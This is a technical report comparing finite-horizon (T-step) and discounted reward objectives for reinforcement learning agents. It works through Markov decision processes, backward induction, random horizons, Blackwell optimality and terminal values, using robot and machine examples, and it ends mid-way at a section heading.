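# T-step reward and discounted reward as objectives for reinforcement learning agents

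## The two objectives and the terms used to compare them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program or robot that takes actions, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. A reward is a number that the agent receives after each action, so "the most reward" has no meaning without a rule for adding up the rewards.

T-step reward and discounted reward are the two main objectives in the field. T-step reward, also called finite-horizon reward, is the sum of the rewards over the next T steps and excludes all later rewards. Discounted reward has no such cutoff, but it multiplies a reward that comes t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it is one step away, about 0.35 if it is ten steps away, and almost nothing if it is a hundred steps away. In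 *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) gave a small example in which the best of three actions depends on the objective, and they warned that anyone who applies these methods should choose the objective carefully.

### Markov decision processes

Most of the theory uses the Markov decision process (MDP) as its model. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to each state s′ afterwards. At each step the agent observes the state, picks an action, receives the reward and moves to the next state.

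*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) explains the model with an office robot that fetches coffee, delivers mail and tidies a laboratory. Its moves might succeed 90% of the time and otherwise leave it where it was. This section uses a simplified version, with rewards made up for illustration. The robot is either in the lab with empty hands or in the user's office with a cup of coffee. In the lab, it can tidy, which earns 0.3 and keeps it there, or go for coffee, which earns no immediate reward. The coffee trip takes one step and succeeds with probability 0.9; if it fails, the robot stays in the lab. In the office, the robot hands over the cup, earns 1 and returns to the lab.

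The Markov assumption is that the current state contains everything about the past that helps to predict the next state. Whether it holds depends on how the designer describes the world. For example, Boutilier and colleagues mention a case where the robot must not let mail wait for more than ten minutes. The reward can depend on the waiting time only if the designer includes that time in the state.

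Rewards in this report lie between 0 and 1. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, uses the same range and notes that his results extend easily to any other interval. Shifting or rescaling every reward does not change which policy is best under either objective, because all policies collect the same number of rewards with the same weights.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state and is the same at every step. A time-dependent policy, which many texts call non-stationary, depends on the state and on k, the number of steps left before the deadline. A policy could also depend on the whole history, but Boutilier and colleagues point out that the state and k are enough to pick the best action when the agent sees the full state and its goal is a sum of per-step rewards. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026),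 in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, describe the best finite-horizon policy as generally "history dependent", which is broader than necessary in the fully observed case.

### The two sums on one scale

The value of a policy π in a state s is the reward that the policy collects from s onwards, averaged over chance. For T-step reward it is

$$V_T^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(s_t,a_t)\,\big|\,s_0=s\big],$$

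and for discounted reward it is

$$V_\gamma^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(s_t,a_t)\,\big|\,s_0=s\big],\qquad 0\le\gamma<1.$$

Papers define the finite sum slightly differently. The sum in Kaelbling and colleagues runs from 0 to h, so it has h+1 rewards. Boutilier and colleagues add a reward for the state in which the agent ends, which is an example of what this report calls a terminal value. T-step reward, as defined above, is the sum of exactly T rewards, with no terminal value.

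With rewards between 0 and 1, the T-step sum is at most T and the discounted sum is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). The raw numbers are therefore hard to compare. Dividing the first by T and multiplying the second by (1−γ) gives the normalised values:

$$\bar V_T^{\pi}(s)=\frac{1}{T}\,V_T^{\pi}(s),\qquad \bar V_\gamma^{\pi}(s)=(1-\gamma)\,V_\gamma^{\pi}(s).$$

Both normalised values lie between 0 and 1. Kakade uses them throughout, though he acknowledges that the literature rarely normalises the discounted sum. He does so because a fixed accuracy requirement on the raw discounted value becomes stricter as γ rises. An error of 0.1 is one part in a hundred of the possible range at γ = 0.9, but one part in a thousand at γ = 0.99, where the raw value can be as large as 100. Without normalisation, theorems about the data needed for learning therefore contain extra factors of 1/(1−γ) that come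 from the choice of units.

A third criterion, average reward, is the long-run reward per step as the number of steps grows without limit:

$$\rho^{\pi}(s)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\,V_T^{\pi}(s).$$

A robot that always goes for coffee needs 1/0.9 steps on average to obtain a cup and one more to deliver it. It therefore earns 1 every 19/9 steps on average, or about 0.474 per step, while a robot that always tidies earns 0.3 per step. For a fixed stationary policy in a finite MDP, normalised T-step reward approaches the policy's long-run average reward per step as T grows, and normalised discounted reward approaches it as γ approaches 1. Kaelbling and colleagues observe that this average does not distinguish between two policies with the same long-run rate when one collects a large amount of reward early on.

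### Working back from the deadline

The tool for finding the best policy is the Bellman equation, which splits a value into the reward of the present step and the value of whatever state comes next. Write V_k(s) for the most reward that any policy can expect from state s with k steps left. Then

$$V_k(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{k-1}(s')\Big],\qquad V_0(s)=0.$$

No reward can be earned after the deadline, so V₀ is zero in every state. V₀ determines V₁, V₁ determines V₂, and so on up to V_T. This procedure, called backward induction, solves the last decision first and works back towards the present. The first four rounds for the office robot are as follows.

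| Steps left | In the lab: tidy now | In the lab: go for coffee now | Better action in the lab | Value in the office with coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.000 | tidy | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.930 | go for coffee | 1.300 |
| 3 | 1.230 | 1.263 | go for coffee | 1.930 |
| 4 | 1.563 | 1.863 | go for coffee | 2.263 |

With one step left, a trip for coffee is useless because no step remains to deliver it. With two or more steps left, going for coffee is always the better action. With two left, the trip leads to the office with probability 0.9, where the last step earns 1, and otherwise leaves the robot in the lab, where the last step earns 0.3. The expected total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93, compared with 0.6 for tidying twice. With three left, the two actions are nearly equal because the robot has a spare step either way, but going for coffee first is slightly better because it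 leaves time to try again after a failed trip.

In this example, the best action in a given state depends on the time step, so no stationary policy matches the best T-step policy. Choosing an action means weighing present reward against V_{k−1}, which is a different function for each k. As the deadline approaches, the relative worth of the next states shifts, and the best action can change as a result. The best action does not always change. If tidying had earned nothing, the robot could have gone for coffee at every step without loss. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) says that the optimal finite-horizon rule "generally varies" with the time step.

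### Why the best discounted policy can ignore the clock

Under discounting, the agent always has an unlimited future ahead. If it is in the lab at step 50, all future rewards carry an extra factor of γ⁵⁰ when measured from the start. This factor scales every option equally, so it doesn't change their ranking. The agent therefore faces the same decision in the lab at step 50 as it would at step 0, and the same action is best.

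The formal version replaces the sequence V₀, V₁, V₂, … by a single function V* that has to satisfy

$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big].$$

This equation does not contain k. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) explains why exactly one function solves it. If two guesses at the value function differ by at most d in any state, putting each into the right-hand side gives two functions that differ by at most γd. The rewards are the same for both, neither averaging over next states nor taking the best action can widen the gap, and the factor γ shrinks it. By a theorem of Banach, an operation that always shrinks gaps by such a factor has exactly one fixed point, and repeating the operation from any starting guess converges to it.

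This repetition is called value iteration. If the starting guess is between 0 and 1/(1−γ), the error after k rounds is at most γ^k/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9, 66 rounds are therefore enough to bring the error below 0.01. When it starts from zero, value iteration is backward induction with γ inserted. Tidying still has the higher value in the first round, but the values converge in later rounds. Without γ, the error is no longer guaranteed to shrink, and the robot's values keep growing by about 0.474 per step forever.

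In each state, any action that attains the maximum on the right-hand side is a best action, and choosing such an action in every state gives a rule that depends only on the state. Belomestny and colleagues prove that a deterministic stationary policy is optimal exactly when its value satisfies the equation, and they use the standard result that such a policy exists when the sets of states and actions are finite. Time-dependent policies can match its value but not exceed it. According to *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), if an optimal policy for an ordinary discounted MDP changes over time, applying the rule it uses at any one time at every step is also optimal.

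For the robot, solving the equation by hand gives a normalised value from the lab of 0.9γ/(1 + 0.9γ) for always going for coffee and 0.3 for always tidying. Always going for coffee is therefore better when γ is above 10/21, or about 0.476, and always tidying is better when γ is below that. At γ = 0.9 the coffee policy scores 0.448. The best four-step policy scores 1.863/4, or 0.466, on the same scale, and both are close to the long-run average of 0.474.

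### Fixed deadlines and receding horizons

Kaelbling and colleagues describe two ways of using the finite-horizon model, only one of which requires the agent to stop after T steps. With a fixed deadline, the agent takes the best action for T steps left, then the best action for T−1 steps left, and so on until it takes its last step and stops. In receding-horizon control, the agent plans T steps ahead, takes the first action of the plan, and then plans T steps ahead again, so the deadline is always T steps away.

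With a fixed deadline of five steps, the office robot goes for coffee whenever it is in the lab, except on the last step, when it tidies. Under receding-horizon control with T = 5, it always acts as if five steps were left, so it never tidies. Its policy is stationary even though each plan maximizes a finite sum of rewards. T now only sets how far ahead the robot plans, and a poor choice can reduce its reward. With T = 1, the robot tidies forever and earns 0.3 per step when it could earn 0.474.

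Engineers know receding-horizon control as model predictive control. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, explains why it is useful for robots whose positions and speeds vary continuously. The controller solves a finite problem from the state it has just measured, so it doesn't have to compute a value for every possible state in advance. But it must finish each calculation before the next command is due.

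### What γ stands for

Kaelbling and colleagues list three readings of the discount factor. One is as an interest rate. If reward invested now grows by 5% per step, a reward one step away is worth 1/1.05 of the same reward today, so γ is about 0.952. Boutilier and colleagues say this reading applies only if the agent can invest the reward.

The discount factor γ can also be the probability of surviving another step. If a robot breaks down with probability 1−γ after each step, its expected total reward, without discounting, equals the discounted sum. The robot lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average, which is ten steps at γ = 0.9. Gazi and colleagues call this average the effective horizon and treat discounting as a "softened" finite horizon, with a random end instead of a fixed one.

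Under a third reading, γ is a mathematical convenience that keeps an infinite sum finite. Without it, two policies may both collect unlimited reward, so their totals no longer rank them. Kaelbling and colleagues name the discounted model's tractability as a dominant reason for the attention it has received. The reading affects how γ should be set. An interest rate or a breakdown rate can be measured, whereas under the third reading the designer chooses γ. Boutilier and colleagues advise first checking that discounting suits the problem.

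Lee adds that γ is part of the objective and is separate from the physical time between decisions. At γ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100 steps, which is ten seconds for a robot that makes ten decisions a second but only one second for a robot that makes a hundred. Designers can overlook that speeding up the controller without changing γ shortens the horizon in seconds.

Discounted reward is the usual objective for tasks without a natural end. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) introduces it as the most classical objective for an infinite horizon, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes the discount factor γ in its definition of the decision process. T-step reward is usual when episodes have a set length, as with a health intervention that lasts a fixed period. It is also usual in the theory of online learning, where *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations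 of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) switches to it after using discounting for most of its other results.

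## How normalised T-step and discounted values relate

For a fixed T, dividing by T scales every policy's value by the same positive number, as does multiplying by 1−γ for a fixed γ. Normalising therefore never changes which policy is best, only how values and errors compare across different values of T or γ.

The office robot that always goes for coffee behaves the same way at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, but its raw discounted value, starting from the lab, rises from about 4.5 to 47.1. The normalised values are 0.448 and 0.471. Nearly all of the tenfold rise in the raw value comes from counting more steps. The small rise that remains after normalising occurs because the wait for the first cup matters less over a longer horizon.

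Normalising also makes errors comparable across all values of γ and T, which is why Kakade does it. A normalised error of 0.01 is always 1% of the possible range.

In normalised form, the value of a policy that takes action a in state s is a weighted average of the present reward and the value of the next state:

$$\bar V_\gamma(s)=(1-\gamma)\,r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\bar V_\gamma(s')\big],\qquad
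\bar V_k(s)=\frac{1}{k}\,r(s,a)+\Big(1-\frac{1}{k}\Big)\mathbb{E}\big[\bar V_{k-1}(s')\big].$$

The present reward has weight 1−γ at every step under discounting, but weight 1/k under T-step reward, where k is the number of steps left. The T-step weight is therefore 1% with a hundred steps left, 50% with two left, and 100% on the last step.

### The cut-off time

A discounted sum has infinitely many terms, but the late ones are tiny. Since no reward exceeds 1, the rewards from step N onwards add at most

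$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=N}^{\infty}\gamma^t=\gamma^N$$

to the normalised value. The cut-off time is the smallest N that brings this remainder down to a chosen error ε. Solving γ^N ≤ ε gives

$$N\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\ln(1/\gamma)},$$

and because ln(1/γ) is at least 1−γ, about ln(1/ε)/(1−γ) steps are always enough. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01 the exact formula gives 458.2, so the cut-off time is 459 steps. The simpler formula gives 461.

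Without normalisation, the remainder is γ^N/(1−γ), which takes 917 steps to fall to 0.01 at γ = 0.99. This is about twice as many steps as with normalisation, even though the agent and rewards are the same, because a threshold of 0.01 is a hundred times stricter for the unnormalised remainder.

| γ | Steps that carry half the weight | 1/(1−γ) | Cut-off time, normalised error 0.01 | Cut-off time, raw error 0.01 |
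|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 10 | 44 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 459 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 | 4,603 | 11,508 |

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) uses "effective horizon" to mean the number of steps that carry half the weight, not 1/(1−γ).

An agent can plan using only the first N terms and lose at most ε in value. Leaving out the later terms lowers each policy's value by between 0 and ε, so the policy with the highest shortened sum is worth at most ε less than the best policy. Kakade notes that the cut-off time also matches the number of rounds after which value iteration gives a nearly optimal policy. He describes a planner by Kearns, Mansour and Ng that simulates possible futures only to this depth.

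The discounted sum cut off at 459 steps differs from 459-step reward because it keeps the discount weights. A reward on the last step counts for about 1% of a reward received now, whereas T-step reward counts both in full.

### Discounted reward as T-step reward with a random T

The reading of γ as a survival probability leads to an exact link between the two objectives. Suppose the robot breaks down with probability 1−γ after each step, whatever it does, and let H be the number of rewards it collects before that happens. It collects the reward t steps from now only if it survives t chances of breaking down, which has probability γ^t. Its expected total reward, with no discounting, is therefore

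$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t\Big]=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\Pr(H>t)\,\mathbb{E}[r_t]=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[r_t]=V_\gamma .$$

The lifetime H equals T with probability (1−γ)γ^(T−1). This is the geometric distribution, and its mean is 1/(1−γ).

The proof assumes that the breakdown is independent of what the robot does. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give an engine failure or a person switching the robot off as examples of such outside causes, and warn that a single γ may be inaccurate if the chance of stopping depends on states or actions. If driving fast made breakdowns more likely, a constant γ would not reflect the added risk. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* presents a model in which the discount factor can vary with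 the time, state, action and next state, and can even exceed 1 at some steps. A factor above 1 cannot be a survival probability, but it can represent a negative interest rate, such as Japan had for eight years from 2016.

Grouping the robot's possible lives by their length turns the discounted value into an average of T-step values:

$$V_\gamma=\sum_{T=1}^{\infty}(1-\gamma)\gamma^{T-1}\,V_T .$$

Multiplying both sides by 1−γ, and writing each V_T as T times its normalised value, gives

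$$\bar V_\gamma=\sum_{T=1}^{\infty}(1-\gamma)^2\,T\,\gamma^{T-1}\;\bar V_T .$$

The weights (1−γ)²Tγ^(T−1) add up to 1, so the normalised discounted value is a weighted average of the normalised values for every possible T. The factor T appears because a long life contains more steps than a short one, so it contributes more to the total. The weights are largest at T = 1/(1−γ) but have a long tail. At γ = 0.99, they peak around T = 100, and the weighted average of T is 199. Hutter, in one of his proofs, regroups a discounted sum in the same way for discount weights of almost any shape.

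### Why the two best policies can still differ

The identity averages V_T for one fixed policy, which must not use advance knowledge of the breakdown. It does not imply that the best discounted policy is also the best T-step policy for any T, because the policy that maximises V_T can differ from one T to another.

For the office robot at γ = 0.9, the best discounted policy is always to go for coffee, which has a normalised value of 0.448 starting from the lab. If the robot learns at the start exactly how many steps it will live, it can follow the best T-step policy for that lifetime, which means tidying instead of setting out for coffee on its last step. Its value, averaged over the same random lifetimes and put on the same scale, then rises to 0.464. In general, an agent that knows its lifetime can do at least as well as one that doesn't, so the average of the best T-step values, with the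 weights above, is at least as large as the best discounted value.

### Other random deadlines

Mandal, Radanović and colleagues (2023), in *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, extend the identity to any random deadline with a finite mean. One of their motivating cases is a user's visit to an online platform, whose length is unknown in advance but follows a predictable distribution. The agent collects its h-th reward only if the visit lasts at least h steps, so the expected total is

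$$\sum_{h=1}^{\infty}\Pr(H\ge h)\,\mathbb{E}[r_h].$$

The weight on each reward is the probability that the random horizon H is long enough to include it. If H always equals T, the weights are 1 for the first T rewards and 0 afterwards, which gives T-step reward. If the chance of stopping is 1 − γ after every step, the weights are 1, γ, γ² and so on, which gives discounted reward. Both objectives are therefore special cases of total reward up to a random horizon. Requiring H to have a finite mean keeps the sum of the weights finite, which excludes some slowly falling weights, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

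Geometric discounting is the special case in which the agent learns nothing about its remaining time from having survived so far. With other random deadlines, the time already survived is informative, so the best action in a state can change over time. Suppose the office robot's shift lasts either one step or three, with equal probability. The weights are then 1, ½ and ½. If the robot starts in the lab, it should tidy on the first step, which gives an expected total of 0.765, compared with 0.632 for going for coffee. If the shift continues, the robot knows that exactly two steps remain and should go for coffee. If that trip fails, it should tidy on the last step.

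To handle such cases, Mandal and colleagues propose an algorithm that keeps a separate table of values for each step up to a cut-off. They tested it on a small simulated taxi task over 100 episodes of random length. When the lengths were geometric with γ = 0.95, averaging 20 steps, it did better than algorithms that assumed a fixed length of 10, 20 or 30. At γ = 0.9 it only matched the best of them. The evidence is limited to one task with ten trials per setting, but it fits the mathematics, in which planning for the average episode length is not the same as planning for a random length.

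Mandal and colleagues measure an algorithm's shortfall against an agent that knows each episode's length in advance. They state that this shortfall is never larger than the shortfall against the best policy without that knowledge, but the robot example is a counterexample. The robot that always goes for coffee has a normalised shortfall of about 0.017 by the first measure and none by the second. The gap between the two measures is the same for every algorithm, so an algorithm that minimises one also minimises the other.

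### Equal horizons with different weights

A common way to match the objectives is to set T = 1/(1−γ), so that the fixed deadline in T-step reward equals the average deadline in discounted reward. The match is only approximate because the two objectives weight later rewards differently. At γ = 0.99 and T = 100, the first reward has a weight of 0.01 in both normalised values. In the T-step value, the weight stays at 0.01 for a hundred steps and then drops to zero. In the discounted value, it falls to 0.0037 by the hundredth step and continues to fall slowly.

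The first T steps carry 1−γ^T of the total discount weight. For γ = 0.99 and T = 100 this is 63.4%, and if T is set to 1/(1−γ), it approaches 1−1/e, or 63.2%, as γ nears 1. The remaining 37% or so falls after step T, where T-step reward has no weight. With γ = 0.99 and T = 100, a policy that earns 1 on every step after the hundredth and nothing before has a normalised T-step value of 0 and a normalised discounted value of 0.366. For a policy that earns 1 on each of the first hundred steps and nothing afterwards, the values are 1 and 0.634.

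These two cases are the worst possible. With T = 1/(1−γ), the normalised values of a given policy differ by at most γ^T, which is always below 1/e (about 0.368). Setting T to the cut-off time of 459 instead raises the worst possible difference to about 0.45, because T-step reward then gives much less weight than discounting to the first 150 steps or so. The difference is much smaller when rewards arrive steadily, as they do for a robot that keeps fetching coffee.

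### Long horizons and average reward

If the normalised T-step value converges as T grows, the normalised discounted value converges to the same limit as γ nears 1. This follows from the weighted average over T, in which horizon T has weight (1−γ)²Tγ^(T−1). As γ nears 1, the total weight on horizons up to any fixed length vanishes. For example, horizons of 100 steps or fewer have 27% of the weight at γ = 0.99 but less than 0.5% at γ = 0.999.

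This argument works for any bounded sequence of rewards, whether or not an MDP produced it. The converse also holds for bounded rewards, by a theorem of Hardy and Littlewood.

For some reward sequences, the average reward never converges. Hutter gives the example of one reward of 1, then two of 0, then four of 1, then eight of 0, with each run twice as long as the one before. The average so far keeps swinging between one third and two thirds, so the normalised T-step value depends on the choice of T, however large T is. A stationary policy in a finite MDP cannot produce such a pattern in its expected rewards, but a time-dependent policy can.

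Hutter's main theorem concerns a different limit, in which the discount weights stay fixed and the starting point moves later and later, instead of γ approaching 1. He compares the average of all rewards so far with the normalised discounted value of the rewards still to come. If both converge as time passes, their limits are equal. The theorem holds for any bounded rewards and any discount weights that never increase and have a finite sum.

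The condition that both values settle does not always hold. Suppose the rewards alternate 1, 0, 1, 0. Their average settles at 0.5, but the discounted value is 1/(1+γ) just before a 1 and γ/(1+γ) just before a 0. At γ = 0.9 it alternates between 0.526 and 0.474 forever. As γ nears 1, both numbers approach 0.5. With γ fixed, the agent's effective horizon stays the same however long it has been running, so the discounted value never averages over enough rewards to smooth out the pattern. Hutter proves that if the horizon grows at least in proportion to the time elapsed, the discounted value settles whenever the average does. He recommends weights of 1/k² at step k, which make the horizon grow this way.

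### Blackwell optimality

A policy's value can have a well-behaved limit even when the sequence of best policies does not. In another of Hutter's examples, an agent can wait as long as it likes, and if it first acts at step k it receives a single reward of (k−1)/k. The best time to act is step T under T-step reward, while under discounting it is step 10 or 11 when γ = 0.99 and step 32 when γ = 0.999. As T grows or γ nears 1, the best time moves later without limit, and the limiting policy waits forever and earns nothing.

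The example needs infinitely many states, because the reward depends on how long the agent has waited. Finite MDPs rule it out. Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has a policy that is best, from every state, for all discount factors close enough to 1. Such a policy is now called Blackwell optimal. In the notation of Dewanto and Gallagher, π* is Blackwell optimal if there is a critical discount factor γ_Bw below 1 such that

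$$V_\gamma^{\pi^*}(s)\ge V_\gamma^{\pi}(s)\qquad\text{for all }\gamma_{\mathrm{Bw}}\le\gamma<1,\ \text{all policies }\pi\text{ and all states }s.$$

For the office robot, always going for coffee is Blackwell optimal. It beats always tidying when γ is above the critical discount factor of 10/21. Dewanto and Gallagher credit Smallwood (1966) with the general result that the range of γ divides into finitely many intervals, with one policy best throughout each.

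An expansion of the discounted value shows what happens near γ = 1. For a fixed stationary policy in a finite MDP,

$$V_\gamma^{\pi}(s)=\frac{\rho^{\pi}(s)}{1-\gamma}+b^{\pi}(s)+e_\gamma^{\pi}(s),$$

where ρ is the average reward, b is a number called the bias, and the last term vanishes as γ nears 1. The bias measures the head start or handicap of a starting state. For the coffee policy it is about −0.25 in the lab, where the robot still has to fetch a cup, and +0.28 in the office, where it already has one. Multiplying the expansion by 1−γ shows that the normalised value differs from the average reward by roughly (1−γ)b.

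When γ is close enough to 1, the first term dominates, so the policy with the higher average reward has the higher discounted value. If two policies have the same average reward, the one with the higher bias has the higher discounted value. Suppose an agent can collect a single reward of 1 on its way to a state that gives 0.5 per step forever, or go straight there and start receiving 0.5 at once. Both policies have an average reward of 0.5, but only the one that collects the extra reward is Blackwell optimal. Maximising average reward is therefore necessary but not sufficient for Blackwell optimality.

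The critical discount factor depends on how long rewards are delayed. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, use an example in which going left earns 1 immediately and going right earns 2 after a delay of five steps. If each choice starts a five-step loop back to the same decision, and the larger reward comes on the fifth step, going right has the higher discounted value when 2γ⁴ > 1, which means γ must be above 0.841. At γ = 0.8, the agent therefore always goes left and earns half the reward it could have. With loops of a hundred steps, the critical value rises to 0.993.

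No single γ below 1 is high enough for every MDP, and the designer often doesn't know the MDP in advance. Naik and colleagues add that most algorithms for learning discounted values become less stable as γ approaches 1, so choosing a very high γ to be safe also has a drawback.

### Whether discounting defines an objective

Naik and colleagues also make a more basic objection about continuing tasks, such as controlling the temperature of a data centre, in which the agent has one unbroken run. They argue that discounting does not define an objective at all for such tasks once the agent uses function approximation. Function approximation here means representing the policy with a formula or neural network that has too few adjustable numbers to cover every possible policy.

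The argument starts from the usual definition of an optimal discounted policy as one whose value in every state is at least as high as any other policy's. Such a policy exists when the agent can choose an action separately for each state. Otherwise, one available policy may have a higher value than another in some states and a lower value in others, and the definition gives no way to choose between them.

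An agent that cannot tell some states apart may have no policy that gives the highest discounted value from all of them. For example, suppose an agent switches between two rooms, A and B, at every step, but cannot tell which one it is in, so it must use the same rule in both. Pressing a red button earns 1 only in room A, and pressing a blue button earns 1 only in room B. At γ = 0.9, always pressing red has a normalised value of 0.526 from room A and 0.474 from room B, and always pressing blue has the reverse. Choosing a button at random, with equal probability, gives 0.5 from both.

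The standard reply is to specify where the agent starts. If μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, then

$$J(\pi)=\sum_s \mu(s)\,\bar V_\gamma^{\pi}(s)$$

gives every policy a single number, and any two policies can be compared. An agent that starts in room A with probability 0.7 should always press red. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes* describes maximising value from a random start state as a typical objective in reinforcement learning. T-step reward needs a start distribution too. With T = 3, red scores two thirds from room A and one third from room B, and blue again scores the reverse.

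Naik and colleagues consider this reply themselves and reject it for continuing tasks. At γ = 0.99, 99% of the weight in J falls on the first 459 steps, while the agent may run for millions and never see its start states again. They suggest weighting each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run. But γ then drops out of the objective. If the first state is drawn from those long-run frequencies, every later state has the same distribution, so the expected reward at every step is the average reward ρ. Any discounted average of these equal numbers is also ρ:

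$$\sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\,\bar V_\gamma^{\pi}(s)=\rho^{\pi},$$

where d^π(s) is the long-run share of time that policy π spends in state s. In the two-room example, every policy scores 0.5. Naik and colleagues conclude that researchers should maximise average reward directly in continuing tasks.

The title of their paper is therefore too strong as a general statement. Discounted reward with a start distribution is a well-defined objective, even with function approximation. They do show that it can be the wrong objective for an agent that never returns to its start states.

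Whether the objection of Naik and colleagues holds depends on whether the agent restarts. Suppose an engineer repairs the robot whenever it breaks down and returns it to a start state drawn from μ. Its long-run reward per step is then its expected reward per life, V_γ, divided by its average life, 1/(1−γ), which equals the normalised discounted value J. Likewise, if the engineer returns the robot to such a state every T steps, its long-run reward per step is the normalised T-step value from μ. Because the start states recur in both cases, the objective measures the reward the robot's owner actually receives. The temperature controller in a data centre may run for years without a restart, and the objection holds for systems like that.

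## What each objective makes an agent do about the end

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the choice of objective with an agent that picks one of three actions at the start and has no further choices. The table below shows the payoffs implied by their totals for each action, with steps counted from 0. Some of these rewards exceed 1, but dividing them all by 11 would not change any ranking.

| Action | Payoff | Best for T-step reward when | Best for discounted reward when |
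|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 a step from step 2 | T is 5 or less | γ is below 0.585 |
| Second | 10 a step from step 5 | T is 6 to 15 | γ is between 0.585 and 0.909 |
| Third | 11 a step from step 6 | T is 17 or more | γ is above 0.909 |

At T = 1 or 2, all three actions tie because none has produced any reward yet. For T ≥ 6, their total rewards are 2(T−2), 10(T−5) and 11(T−6), so the second and third tie at 110 when T = 16. The discounted totals are 2γ², 10γ⁵ and 11γ⁶, each divided by 1−γ. The second action therefore has a higher discounted total than the first when γ³ exceeds 0.2, and the third has a higher discounted total than the second when γ exceeds 10/11.

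Kaelbling and colleagues state that the second action is best at a horizon of 1,000. This appears to be a slip, because with these payoffs the second action earns 9,950 and the third earns 10,934. They also give the first action a total of 6 at a horizon of 5, which includes only five rewards. Their formula has six terms and would give 8.

An agent that maximises 5-step reward takes the first action. If the world carries on after the fifth step, the agent is stuck with 2 a step when it could have had 11. The 5-step reward doesn't include this loss, which comes after the fifth step. Discounting gives later steps some weight, which can change the choice even when the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), equals T. At T = 15, the second action beats the third by 100 to 99, but at γ = 14/15 the third action is better.

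### Using up the machine

The agent in that example makes its only choice at the start. A T-step agent that acts throughout can also do damage just before the deadline. For example, an agent might run a machine. If it maintains the machine, it gets a reward of 0.8 on that step and the machine keeps working. If it overruns the machine, it gets a reward of 1 on that step, but the machine breaks and the reward is 0 on every later step.

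Backward induction gives the best T-step policy. With one step left, overrunning earns 1 and maintaining earns 0.8, so the agent overruns. With two or more steps left, overrunning immediately earns 1 in total, while waiting until the last step to overrun earns at least 1.8. The agent therefore maintains the machine until the last step and then breaks it. Over ten steps it earns 8.2, or 0.82 a step, compared with 0.80 for an agent that maintains throughout.

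This is the right policy if the owner will scrap the machine after ten steps. If a second block of ten steps follows, the agent starts it with a broken machine and earns nothing, so its average over both blocks is 0.41. A longer deadline only postpones the damage. An agent with T = 1,000 also breaks the machine on its last step and earns nothing in every later block.

A discounted agent compares a reward of 1 for overrunning the machine with a discounted total of 0.8/(1−γ) for maintaining it forever. Maintaining is better when γ is above 0.2, and the comparison is the same at every step, so such an agent never overruns the machine. Receding-horizon control also protects the machine if T is at least 2, because the agent never reaches a step that it treats as its last.

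### Terminal values

The designer can repair the T-step objective by adding a terminal value F(s), which depends on the state s in which the agent ends. Backward induction then starts from V₀ = F instead of V₀ = 0. On the last step, maintaining the machine is worth 0.8 + F(working) and overrunning it is worth 1 + F(broken). The agent maintains the machine if

$$F(\text{working})-F(\text{broken})>0.2 .$$

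The same condition also stops it from overrunning the machine earlier, since an earlier breakdown costs it more.

Someone has to supply F, which ideally gives each state the reward the agent could still earn from it after the deadline. If exactly ten more steps follow, a working machine is worth 8.2 and a broken one 0. An agent with these terminal values acts as it would with a single deadline of twenty steps, so it still breaks the machine on step twenty. In general, using the best m-step value as the terminal value of a T-step problem gives the best policy for T + m steps, so the agent still faces a deadline, but m steps later.

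The ideal value often takes too much computation to find, because finding it means solving the part of the problem that the deadline was meant to cut off. If the owner can sell the machine, the difference in price between a working one and a broken one can sometimes serve as an estimate of the gap in value. Hutter notes that chess programs commonly search a limited number of moves ahead and add a heuristic reward at the end of the search. Trained agents can use bootstrapping, which replaces the missing rewards with an estimate of future value learned from experience.

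For the machine above, any terminal gap larger than 0.2 leads to the right action, so a rough estimate is enough. In other problems, an estimate that is too high can also lead to the wrong action. Suppose running the machine normally carries a 1% risk of breaking it on each step, and the agent can instead leave it idle, which earns nothing and carries no risk. With a terminal gap of 100, each step of running the machine earns 0.8 but lowers expected terminal value by 1, so the agent leaves it idle for all ten steps. If only ten more steps follow the deadline, a working machine cannot be worth more than 10 then. The risk therefore lowers expected terminal value by at most 0.1 a step, and the agent should run the machine.

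A designer may also leave out the terminal value on purpose, to build an agent whose objective does not depend on what happens after its task.

### Plans that the agent never carries out

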